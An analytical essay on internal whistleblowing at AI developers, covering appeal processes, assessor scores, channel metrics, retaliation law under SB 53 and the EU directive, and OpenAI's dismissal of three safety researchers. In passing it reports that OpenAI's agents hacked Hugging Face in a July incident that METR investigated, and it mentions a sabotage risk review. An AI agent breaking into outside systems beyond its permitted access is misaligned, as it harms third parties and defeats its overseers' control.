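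An appeal should concern specific faults: evidence the investigator missed, a conflict of interest, a finding that does not follow from the facts, or a decision that does not address the reporter's concern. Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal and reply in writing. An anonymous reporter can appeal through the same channel they used to report. The accused should also have the right to appeal, since an investigator can wrong them as easily as the reporter, and OpenAI promises a process that is fair to both sides.

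Appeals need not take much staff time, though developers may worry that every disappointed reporter will appeal. Suppose a company receives 100 reports a year, of which 60 are valid. Its investigators correctly reject the 40 mistaken reports and wrongly reject 12 of the valid ones. If half of the people whose reports were wrongly rejected appeal, and a tenth of those whose reports were correctly rejected do, the company gets 10 appeals. At 15 hours each, they take 150 hours a year, less than a tenth of one full-time job. A reviewer who corrects two-thirds of the mistakes that are appealed would reinstate four valid reports, one of which might be about a weapons test.

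The board could also use appeals to judge the investigators. If the reviewer overturns four findings in ten, the first investigations are poor. If the reviewer has overturned none in 50 appeals, either the investigators are excellent or the appeal is a formality, and the board should read a few of the files to find out which.

### What outside assessors have found

AIWI and the Future of Life Institute have both assessed these policies, and their methods matter because the results are easy to over-read.

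AIWI compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with the EU directive and with principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. It cross-checked the policy against data from the institute's index. Scholars, lawyers and a former Apple employee who had faced retaliation contributed to and reviewed the analysis. AIWI made 13 recommendations. In January 2026, it reported that the new policy addressed eight of them "significantly or partially", including three of the five it considered critical.

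AIWI calls this result preliminary, and "significantly or partially" covers a wide range. By AIWI's description, at least two of the three critical improvements are partial: the larger role for Compliance and the separate category for safety concerns. If a partial improvement counts as half, OpenAI's total is between 4.5 and 7 out of 13. AIWI still found several points missing or unclear, including independence, appeals, and monitoring of how well the channel works.

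The Future of Life Institute drew the 29 points in its index from the EU directive, ISO 37002 and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and added some specific to AI. A separate panel of seven experts graded each company's governance as a whole. The table compares the summer 2026 scores on independence and oversight with those from the previous edition, in winter 2025.

| Score out of 10, winter 2025 → summer 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
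|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person or team receives reports | 4 → 5 | 6 → 3 | 6 → 8 | 6 → 3 |
| Independent investigators with AI expertise | 0 → 10 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 10 | 0 → 5 |
| Separate channel for reports about executives | 7 → 0 | 5 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 5 → 0 |
| Appeal to an independent body | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 |
| Measures of how well the channel works | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

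Google told the institute in 2026 that nothing had changed since the previous year's survey, yet its score changed on 11 of the 29 items, and by five or more points on five of them. Its new score of 5 for appeals is one of these, so it is weak evidence that Google's staff can appeal. The institute may have found new documents or reread the old ones. Either way, a difference of a few points on a single item may reflect the scoring more than the company's practices, and this applies to every company in the table.

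The overall ranking is just as fragile. The institute apparently averages the scores within five categories and then averages the categories, which puts Anthropic slightly ahead of Google and OpenAI. Averaging the 29 points directly would put all three between 5.8 and 5.9. The panel gave them more distinct grades for governance (B for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and C− for Google), but those grades also reflect each company's legal structure and record with staff.

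The trend is more informative. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 3.6, Anthropic 2.4 and Google 1.5, so all three have risen a long way in a year. Some of the rise must come from companies disclosing more of their rules, since undisclosed rules score 0. All three still score well below ISO 37002, which the institute rated on the same scale in 2025. A company that followed the standard would have got about 8.4.

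The assessors disagree about whether OpenAI has a separate process for reports about executives. AIWI found none in OpenAI's policy, while the institute gave OpenAI full marks for having one. This is probably because OpenAI told the institute in its survey that staff can report to a board member or committee, whereas AIWI was judging the policy that staff can read. Staff who need to reach the board won't find that route if it appears only in a survey answer.

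Both assessors agree that OpenAI has not published an appeal procedure or any measures of how its channel performs. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because their standards overlap and AIWI also used the institute's data. But anyone can confirm both points by reading the policy.

### Figures that would show whether a channel works

A company could follow a good policy badly, so the assessors also want figures on what happens to reports. The figures AIWI lists are the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters are. It would also help to know how long cases take and what share of reports investigators substantiate. Each of these figures could have a worrying explanation or an innocent one.

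| Figure | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few reports | Staff don't trust the channel | Little goes wrong, or managers fix it first |
| Many anonymous reports | Staff fear retaliation | The anonymous tool is easy to use |
| Slow closure | Investigators neglect cases | The cases are hard |
| Few substantiated reports | Investigators don't look closely | Staff report early, on suspicion |
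| No retaliation complaints | Victims expect no help | Nobody suffered retaliation |
| Low satisfaction | The answers are poor | Many reporters were mistaken and dislike hearing it |

A company can also improve most of these figures without handling reports any better. Suppose it receives 12 reports in January, closes eight easy ones in ten days each, and leaves the other four open all year. Its average time to close a case is ten days, because the average excludes open cases. Publishing the age of open cases would reveal the four it neglected.

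The share of reports that are substantiated is an especially risky target, because a manager could raise it by discouraging uncertain people from reporting. If one company substantiates 8 of 10 reports and another substantiates 20 of 50, the first has the higher percentage, but the second has found more than twice as many problems, perhaps because its staff don't wait for proof before reporting.

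A company could get a figure that is harder to misread by surveying all its staff, asking who saw a problem in the past year, and comparing the answer with the number who reported one. If 60 people saw a problem and 15 reported it, the company is not hearing from three-quarters of those who saw one, however many reports it receives. The Future of Life Institute suggests a similar check, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Stubben and Welch link more reports to fewer lawsuits, but that does not settle how many reports a company should want.

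An outsider could also reinvestigate a random sample of closed cases, which would test the findings themselves. The sample has to be large enough to rule out a high error rate. If the outsider rechecks five cases and finds no mistakes, the investigators could still be getting up to 45% of cases wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 20 cases, the limit falls to about 14%.

Small numbers also make publication difficult. If a developer announces that it substantiated one report about biological testing in the spring, everyone on the launch team will know which report it was. The developer could instead publish totals covering two or three years, and give the detailed figures only to its board and an outside reviewer.

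### What developers have published

The institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies in other industries that publish yearly statistics on internal reports. In its summer 2026 index, it gave all nine AI developers a score of 0 for measuring how well their reporting channels work.

Anthropic has gone a little further than that score suggests. In its December 2025 policy, it committed to checking compliance through ongoing monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI knew of no other leading developer that had publicly promised this, but it had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

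Anthropic has also shared at least one usage figure with an outside reviewer. During the sabotage review, METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policies applied to the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety framework that related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

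METR deserves credit for asking, and Anthropic for letting METR publish the answer. But a count of zero on such a narrow subject is hard to interpret. If three employees had each seen a possible breach, and each had a 30% chance of reporting it, there would still be about a 34% chance that Anthropic received no reports. METR made a similar point about incidents in general when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting them, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing.

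Next time, a reviewer could ask how many reports the company received on any subject, how many informal questions staff asked about possible breaches, and how old the oldest open case is. It could then choose 20 employees itself, rather than let the company choose them, and ask whether they know where to send a report.

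## Protection from retaliation after the report

The engineer who reported the missing test may get a full answer in April and a poor appraisal in June. If the director who approved the launch wrote the appraisal, the engineer and every colleague who knows about the report will wonder whether she was marked down for making it. The company therefore also has to protect her from retaliation after it gives its final answer, and the law determines what she can do if the company fails.

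### How a reporter proves retaliation

The employee usually has to show that she made a report the law protects, that her employer then harmed her, and that the report helped cause the harm. The employer can then try to show that it had a legitimate reason. Laws differ mostly in how much each side has to prove.

The company's messages can help an engineer prove that she reported a concern. A dated acknowledgement that summarises the concern is good evidence of what she said and when, whereas a manager may not remember a conversation over lunch. If she reported anonymously, she should keep her case number, because she may later need to show that the report was hers. She would also need evidence that the director accused of retaliating knew or guessed who wrote it.

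Some kinds of retaliation are easier to challenge in court than others. California courts generally look for an act that materially affects someone's job, such as a demotion, so a few unfriendly looks wouldn't count. The EU Whistleblower Directive covers more kinds of harm, including poor appraisals, ostracism and damage to a person's reputation on social media. It also forbids threats of retaliation and attempted retaliation.

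The causal link is the hardest part to prove, since few managers write down that they are punishing somebody for a report. The engineer has to rely on indirect evidence. Perhaps her last four appraisals were good, the director can't name a mistake that explains the change, and a colleague who missed the same deadlines kept a high rating.

SB 53 makes this easier. The engineer only has to show that her report was more likely than not a *contributing factor*, meaning one of the reasons for the harm. The developer must then show by *clear and convincing evidence*, a standard well above "more likely than not", that it would have treated her the same way for legitimate and independent reasons if she had never reported. According to LawAI, employees outside the covered group get a similar reversal of the burden of proof if they suffer retaliation for reporting a breach of SB 53.

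Suppose a court thinks there is a 60% chance that the report influenced the appraisal, and a 65% chance that the engineer would have received the same appraisal anyway because she missed two deadlines. The developer would win if it only had to show that its explanation was more likely true than not, but it would probably lose under SB 53. The engineer would do worst under the rule for retaliation claims in Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination. She would have to prove that she would not have received the appraisal without the report, which the court thinks is only 35% likely.

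In the European Union, the engineer only has to show that she reported and then suffered a detriment. Article 21 of the directive then requires the court to presume that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". This helps her most when the company holds all the evidence about the director's motives.

Even if the engineer wins, a large developer may not have to pay much. LawAI points out that California's labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with a maximum of $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit is a greater threat, because the engineer can claim damages and ask for an injunction. An injunction could be worth more to her than the money if it kept her in her job while the case continued.

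SB 53 also protects only the employee. LawAI notes that the directive extends to family members, which could matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. If the engineer's husband worked for the same developer, the director could block his promotion instead of hers.

### Good faith and reasonable cause

A covered employee can use SB 53's anonymous channel if she believes in good faith what she reports, but she has a retaliation claim only if she also had reasonable cause to believe it.

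Suppose two engineers report that a test result is missing. One searched the launch records and asked a member of the launch team, who couldn't find the result either. The other only overheard a rumour. Both are sincere, so both may use the reporting channel. The engineer who searched probably has reasonable cause, even if the result later turns up in another folder. The one who heard the rumour may have no retaliation claim if the company works out who she is and demotes her.

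LawAI considers the reasonable-cause standard friendly to whistleblowers because it can protect them even when they are wrong. The EU directive has a similar condition. But the standard is harder to apply to a danger than to a missing document. If half of the experts on a model's persuasive abilities think the model is safe, an engineer can't easily predict whether a judge will find her alarm reasonable.

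A company can protect people whom the law leaves out. OpenAI partly does this by promising to protect people who raise safety concerns that involve no breach of law. But it defines good faith as a "reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, and bad faith as raising a concern the person knows is false or misleading. The engineer who repeated the rumour fits neither definition. OpenAI could fix this by protecting everyone who doesn't report in bad faith.

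The objection to such generous protection is that people will abuse it. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. *Whistleblower protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested this with a theoretical model and a laboratory experiment. It compared protection for people who believe they have seen misconduct with protection that depends on the facts. Belief-based protection was easier to get and produced more reports, both truthful and fraudulent. The fraudulent reports weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Fact-based protection reduced these problems.

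This is a real drawback, and it fits the earlier example of a team with more reports than it can examine. But fact-based protection would also deter honest people who aren't sure. In the earlier model, an engineer who is 60% sure that the test is missing expects a benefit of 27 from reporting, against a burden of 25, so she reports. Suppose instead that she is protected only if she turns out to be right, and that her risk of retaliation is 0.1 if she is right and 0.3 if she is wrong. Her overall risk rises to 0.18 and the burden to 41, so she keeps quiet, even though a developer should want to hear about a possible weapons test failure from someone who is 60% sure.

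A developer can also discourage false reports more directly than a legislature can. It can discipline people who knowingly lie, and it can dismiss a poor performer who has made a report if her poor record predates it.

### Reporting only inside the company

Employees who follow their company's advice and report internally can lose one of the strongest US protections. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, which owns data centres, told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. The company fired him before he told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, so its ban on retaliation didn't cover him.

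The ruling left other protections in place, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud internally. They normally have 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, whereas Dodd-Frank allows at least six years to sue and awards double back pay.

AIWI warns AI insiders about the case, but the case matters only for some of their concerns. If a developer lied to investors about its safety testing, an engineer who knew might have a claim under securities law, and she would be safer if she told the SEC before her manager or at the same time. If the developer skipped a test but didn't mislead investors, Dodd-Frank probably wouldn't help her wherever she reported it. SB 53 protects covered employees who report only to a superior, and a pending federal bill would protect internal reports about AI more widely.

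This ruling now gives a careful lawyer a reason to send a client with a securities concern straight to the regulator, which is bad for a company that wants to hear about problems first. The developer could weaken that reason by promising in employment contracts that people who report internally will have the same remedies as people who go to the SEC. The same promise in a policy would offer less protection because, as AIWI notes, the standard clauses in US technology contracts preserve management's freedom to dismiss people.

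### How often reporters suffer retaliation

AIWI tells insiders that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, a figure it attributes to research by Kohn and colleagues. The figure is widely repeated and makes internal reporting look very dangerous. AIWI adds that raising concerns internally "may actually increase" the personal risk.

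The figure can't support that conclusion, because it is a share of retaliation cases, not the chance that a report leads to retaliation. Most reporters start inside the company, so most people who suffer retaliation will have started there too. Suppose 950 people report internally and 50 go outside. If 10% of the internal reporters and 20% of the outside ones suffer retaliation, there will be 95 internal cases and 10 outside ones. Internal reporters then make up just over 90% of the cases, even though outside reporters are twice as likely to suffer retaliation.

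To measure the risk of retaliation, researchers have to start with everyone who reported. Several surveys do this, and their estimates of the share who faced retaliation range from about a fifth to about four-fifths.

| Who reported | What they suffered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Australian public servants, 2006–2007 | Bad treatment by managers or colleagues | 22% |
| US federal employees who thought others had identified them, 2010 | Threats or acts of reprisal | About a third |
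| 30 well-known whistleblowers | Retaliation, on the public evidence | 57–67% |
| US employees, 2020 | Retaliation | 79% |
| Whistleblowers in the second Australian study | Negative repercussions | 81% |

The surveys count different things. "Negative repercussions" can cover much more than retaliation by a manager. The federal figure comes from the Merit Systems Protection Board's survey and leaves out people whose identity stayed secret, so the share among all reporters was probably lower. The 79% figure comes from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, whose equivalent for 2017 was 44%. Retaliation by American managers is unlikely to have nearly doubled in three years, so part of the rise may reflect who answered or how they understood the question.

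All the surveys except the study of well-known whistleblowers, which used public evidence, rely on people's own judgement of why something bad happened to them. Some reporters will blame their report for a poor appraisal they would have got anyway, and others will never learn that they missed a promotion because they reported. A better study would compare reporters with colleagues who saw similar problems and said nothing. If 30% of the reporters and 12% of the silent colleagues got a poor appraisal within a year, reporting might account for the difference of 18 percentage points.

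No such figures exist for AI developers. The earlier model's risk of 0.1 is lower than any of the surveys suggest, but the retaliation in that model was also worse than most of what the surveys count. Someone who expects colleagues to be unfriendly should use a higher *r* and a much lower *L*.

### What a company can do before anyone sues

OpenAI forbids retaliation against people who report misconduct, help others report it, take part in an investigation or refuse to take part in misconduct. Its definition of retaliation includes subtle treatment, such as intentionally isolating someone. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which an angry director would probably use to disguise a reprisal. The exclusion is fair in principle, since reporting a problem shouldn't excuse poor work. It would be safer if a manager accused in a report could not write the reporter's next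 appraisal.

After closing some misconduct cases, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days later to ask whether she needs support or has suffered retaliation. The cases it names are about retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace, and its process for safety concerns has no such check. AIWI welcomed the checks as an answer to its criticism of companies that stop communicating, but OpenAI does not commit to making them.

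The check also comes too early to catch some retaliation. If the company closes the engineer's case on 2 April, the check falls between 2 and 17 May, before she receives her poor appraisal in June. Managers decide on appraisals, promotions and share awards once or twice a year, and a director who wants to avoid suspicion can easily wait for the next round.

A developer could instead contact the reporter one, three, six and twelve months after the case closes. If 70 people a year reported under their own names and each contact took half an hour, this would take 140 hours a year. Compliance should also check her appraisals and pay for itself, because she may not know how they compare with her colleagues'. It could send anonymous reporters the same questions through the two-way channel, without trying to identify them.

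Over several years, the board could find a pattern in the records that no single case would prove. Suppose 10% of staff normally get a low rating. Among 60 staff who had filed reports, about six would be expected to get one. Chance alone would give low ratings to 15 or more of them less than once in 1,000 tries. If the board found 15, it would still have to rule out other explanations, such as staff reporting more often when they are already in conflict with a manager.

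The developer could require someone outside the reporter's management line to approve any dismissal, demotion or pay cut within a year of a report, since checks made afterwards come too late to stop it. This person would ask for the evidence for the decision, compare the case with similar ones and record the reason. The rule should cover people who raised concerns in ordinary meetings as well as those who used the hotline, since OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in the course of their work.

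### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety and had been outspoken about it. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in its investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. Balesni was seeking an agreement between companies to keep models' written reasoning open to inspection. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing down AI development so that safety work can catch up. Nothing in the published accounts shows that any of them had filed a formal report, though they say they had raised concerns inside the company.

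*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes what led to the dismissals. On 1 September, The Information published details of a technique reportedly used by OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

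Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the statement OpenAI gave in reply on 9 October. The table combines the letter and the statement with what both sides told reporters.

| Subject | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
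| Reason for the dismissals | A pretext for punishing safety advocacy or work with outsiders | Repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information |
| Contact with outside researchers | Part of their jobs; they shared no confidential information | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
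| An executive's email | IT failed to remove Wang's access; she opened a message by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |
| Explanation given | Nothing in writing about what they had mishandled | The breach of trust went beyond what the letter described; individual cases are generally private |

The accounts are partly compatible. The three could have broken a rule that many colleagues also broke, and OpenAI could have enforced it against them because they were troublesome. KJZZ quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had done or when. If that is accurate, he had little chance to correct a mistake. The researchers also mention rumours about a leaked board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

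OpenAI can cite its written Raising Concerns Policy, which lists the use of non-approved communication channels and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as examples of misconduct. But the researchers say that the company was still working out its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself, and that Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Anthropic gave its staff clearer guidance in October, when it told them to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

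SB 53 might not help the three even if their account is right. As LawAI describes it, the law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, and METR and Redwood are none of these. Their objections inside OpenAI could count if they had reasonable cause to believe they were describing a breach of law or a catastrophic danger, but an argument that METR should have more access would be hard to fit into either category. If they had made a protected report and showed that it contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

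### Later developments

After the first news reports, Representative Greg Casar said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November.

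*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) argues that the dismissals prove voluntary oversight doesn't work. The dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed an accord with the White House that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show why OpenAI acted, and Koch runs AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers. The article's stronger point is that outsiders have only OpenAI's word for what its investigation found.

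The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. But OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that will examine the company's safety work from the inside. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

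Some of the restrictions affect anyone who wants to raise a concern with an assessor. According to an NPR story reposted by Head Topics, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes another term that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms may protect trade secrets, but an engineer who fears her director could not use an assessor as a confidential channel.

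### What colleagues could infer

Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that current staff had not commented publicly, which could mean they were frightened, agreed with the decision or didn't know enough to judge.

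Staff would also remember earlier disputes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, says OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 because he had taken security concerns to the board. OpenAI denied that those concerns led to his departure. In January 2026 it fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Ropek reports in *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired* (2026) that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, which she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

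On the other side, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) explains that top researchers are so scarce that they have great leverage over their employers. A company would need a strong reason to lose three of them at once. OpenAI also continues to employ many people who criticise it in public.

The earlier model can be used to show how much the explanation could matter. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 20% chance that a company punishes critics on pretexts. She puts *r* at 0.3 if it does and 0.05 if it doesn't, so her average is 0.1, as before. Suppose also that a punitive company is ten times as likely as a fair one to dismiss three prominent safety researchers together, and that after doing so, a fair company can give an independently confirmed explanation 40% of the time and a punitive one 5% of the time. These figures are invented and don't estimate the chance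 that OpenAI acted unfairly.

| What the colleague knows | Chance that the company is punitive | *r* | Minimum *p* for reporting | Does she report at *p* = 0.45? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 0.10 | 0.25 | Yes |
| The company dismissed three critics | 71% | 0.23 | 0.51 | No |
| It gave only a vague explanation | 80% | 0.25 | 0.55 | No |
| An independent reviewer confirmed its explanation | 24% | 0.11 | 0.27 | Yes |

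The dismissals themselves cause most of the damage. A vague explanation adds little, because even a fair company often has to be vague, and a confirmed explanation undoes nearly all of the damage. The colleague might also draw a narrower lesson, such as never to discuss work on Signal. She would then keep reporting internally but be more careful with outsiders. Clear rules on outside contacts, which the three asked for in their letter, would make that lesson more likely.

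### What an independent review could have settled

Much of the disagreement is about facts that a reviewer could check. IT records should show whether Wang asked nearly a year earlier for the access to be removed, and the executive could say how soon she reported opening the message. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, so there may be a message granting it. The reviewer could compare the version he shared with the internal one to see whether he removed the company's secrets.

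The most useful comparison would be with people OpenAI did not dismiss. The Wall Street Journal reports that security staff also questioned others. If ten employees had used Signal with outside researchers and OpenAI fired only the three best-known critics, the policy would look like a pretext. If it had fired everyone who shared the same kind of information, including people who had never criticised the company, its account would be much more credible. The reviewer should also ask who made the decision, when they made it and whether they had discussed the researchers' views on safety.

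Some questions would remain. The disappearing messages may be gone for good, and their absence doesn't show whether there was a leak. A manager can also have mixed motives without writing any of them down. The reviewer would then have to say that the evidence was inconclusive, which would still be more informative than a statement from each side that its own supporters already believe.

OpenAI has fair reasons not to publish its evidence, which concerns named people and perhaps the design of its models. But it could let a reviewer see everything and publish a page of findings. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which received the researchers' letter, could appoint a reviewer both sides accept. A review before the dismissals would have been better, because the three researchers could have answered the allegations privately. A two-week delay need not have put any secrets at risk, because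 OpenAI could have suspended the researchers' access while keeping them on full pay.

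## What happens when the developer does not respond adequately

The company may stop replying to the engineer who reported the missing test. Suppose it acknowledges her report on 10 March, promises an update by 10 April and then sends nothing. If it hasn't punished her, the law on retaliation doesn't help. Her options depend on where she works and on whether a statute, or only the company's policy, requires the company to answer her.

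### Whether a published promise binds the company

Most American technology companies employ their staff *at will*, so either side can end the job at any time without giving a reason. In *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), the California Supreme Court accepted that written personnel policies can still create enforceable contract terms. But it also observed that courts usually let a signed at-will agreement prevail over an implied promise that contradicts it.

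A promise of updates should be easier to enforce than a promise of job security because it doesn't contradict an at-will clause. The company can keep the right to dismiss the engineer and still owe her an answer. Vague wording is a bigger obstacle than the at-will clause, since a court would struggle to enforce OpenAI's "target" of two business days for an acknowledgement, or a policy that Compliance's role includes communicating outcomes "to the extent appropriate".

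The company can also change its policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the same court let an employer end an open-ended job-security policy after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice and without interfering with vested benefits. A developer could probably withdraw a promise of updates in the same way, though an engineer with an open case could argue that she relied on the promise when she reported.

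Even if she won, she might get very little. Contract damages compensate for a loss, and a company's silence rarely costs a reporter money. A judge might order the company to send the update, but the lawsuit would cost her far more than the update is worth.

To make its promise to respond to reports binding, a developer can put it in the employment contract, state that staff may enforce it, and apply the version in force on the day a report arrives. The developer also needs to set a consequence for breaking the promise that doesn't depend on proving a loss. For example, if the company misses a deadline by two weeks, the case could go automatically to a board committee, and the reporter could take it to a named regulator without going to court or breaching her confidentiality agreement.

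Consumer regulators may also take an interest in a developer's public promises. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating possible consumer protection violations and has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent AI security incidents and other matters. The commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a developer that advertised prompt investigations while ignoring its staff would take some risk. But the deception has to matter to customers, and few people choose a chatbot based on how its developer handles internal reports.

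### What a missed update costs under SB 53

California law requires the monthly update, but the law's largest penalty, a fine of up to $1 million, doesn't cover it. In the text the Legislature passed, that fine is in the Business and Professions Code and applies to a large developer that fails to publish or send a document required by that part of the law, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The monthly update requirement is in the Labor Code.

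The Labor Code section has its own remedies. A court may order the company to pay the attorney's fees of anyone who wins a lawsuit over a breach. A covered employee may also ask for a temporary injunction, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. Read literally, the section allows these remedies for a missed update, because it contains the update duty as well as the ban on retaliation.

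The company could reasonably argue that legislators had retaliation in mind, because the rules on injunctions refer to "the claim of the retaliation" and the rule on the burden of proof applies when the employer has acted against somebody. The section also sets no damages for a missed update. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court refused to let an employee sue under a Labor Code section on tips because it found no sign that the legislature had intended such lawsuits. The clause on attorney's fees puts the engineer in a stronger position, and SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally. She could probably sue for an order requiring the company to send the updates, but the question is unsettled.

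The $10,000 labour penalty is more doubtful. LawAI traces it to section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general ban on retaliation, whereas the update duty is in section 1107.1. LawAI implies that the fine might also apply to other whistleblower rules, but a company would argue that a penalty for breaking one section doesn't extend to another.

California's Private Attorneys General Act may fill part of the gap. It lets employees sue on the state's behalf, generally for $100 per affected employee per pay period when the Labor Code sets no other penalty. If the company pays every two weeks, failing to update one reporter for six months would cost it $1,300. Even that penalty is uncertain, because the act excludes certain notice requirements and a court might treat an update as a notice.

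| Remedy | Who can seek it | Does it reach a missed update? | What it would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of up to $1 million | Attorney general | No, unless the company's framework promises updates | A fine |
| Injunction | Covered employee | Probably | An order to send the update |
| Attorney's fees | A plaintiff who wins | Probably | Her legal costs |
| Labour penalty of up to $10,000 | Labour commissioner | Doubtful | A small fine |
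| Private Attorneys General Act | Employee, for the state | Unclear | About $100 per pay period |

An anonymous reporter can't easily sue over a missing message without showing that the report was hers. A court might let her use a pseudonym in public, but the company's lawyers would almost certainly learn her name. This makes the channel's rules hardest to enforce for the people who most need its anonymity.

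The penalties also create a bad incentive for the company to tell the engineer as little as possible. A knowingly false statement to her about compliance with the framework could cost the company $1 million, while silence may cost it almost nothing.

A developer can correct this without waiting for a new law. SB 53 requires a developer's published framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its safety processes. If the developer included its promise to answer people who report concerns, breaking that promise would violate the framework, and the attorney general could seek the larger penalty. The developer could remove the promise later, but if the change was material, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Few companies will do this voluntarily, but one that did would give its staff good reason to believe the promise.

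### Taking the report to California's attorney general

The engineer doesn't have to settle a dispute about updates before reporting outside the company. As a covered employee, she can report directly to the attorney general or call the state's whistleblower hotline. According to LawAI, the attorney general refers hotline calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation.

California's options depend on what she reports. If the framework required the missing test, the attorney general can sue. LawAI finds that if she reports a danger that breaks no rule, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks either. California would still protect her for reporting the danger, and the attorney general could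 pass her warning to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency.

She can also report the developer's failure to update her. SB 53's protection for reporting violations covers only its Business and Professions Code chapter, which doesn't contain the duty to update. But California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a violation of any state statute to the authorities, and the duty to update is statutory. A careful report would describe both the missing test and the missing update.

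LawAI criticises California for not requiring confidentiality when an employee reports to the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services. The separate statute that created the hotline does require officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, but does not address later stages. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, so the director could not use one to get a copy.

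Other outside reports are riskier. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency, and that the "federal authority" to which employees may report might not include members of Congress. If the engineer wrote to the House Democrats who questioned OpenAI about its dismissals, she might have less protection than if she called the hotline. Giving the information to a formal congressional inquiry would be safer, because California's general law covers information about suspected violations given to a public body conducting an inquiry.

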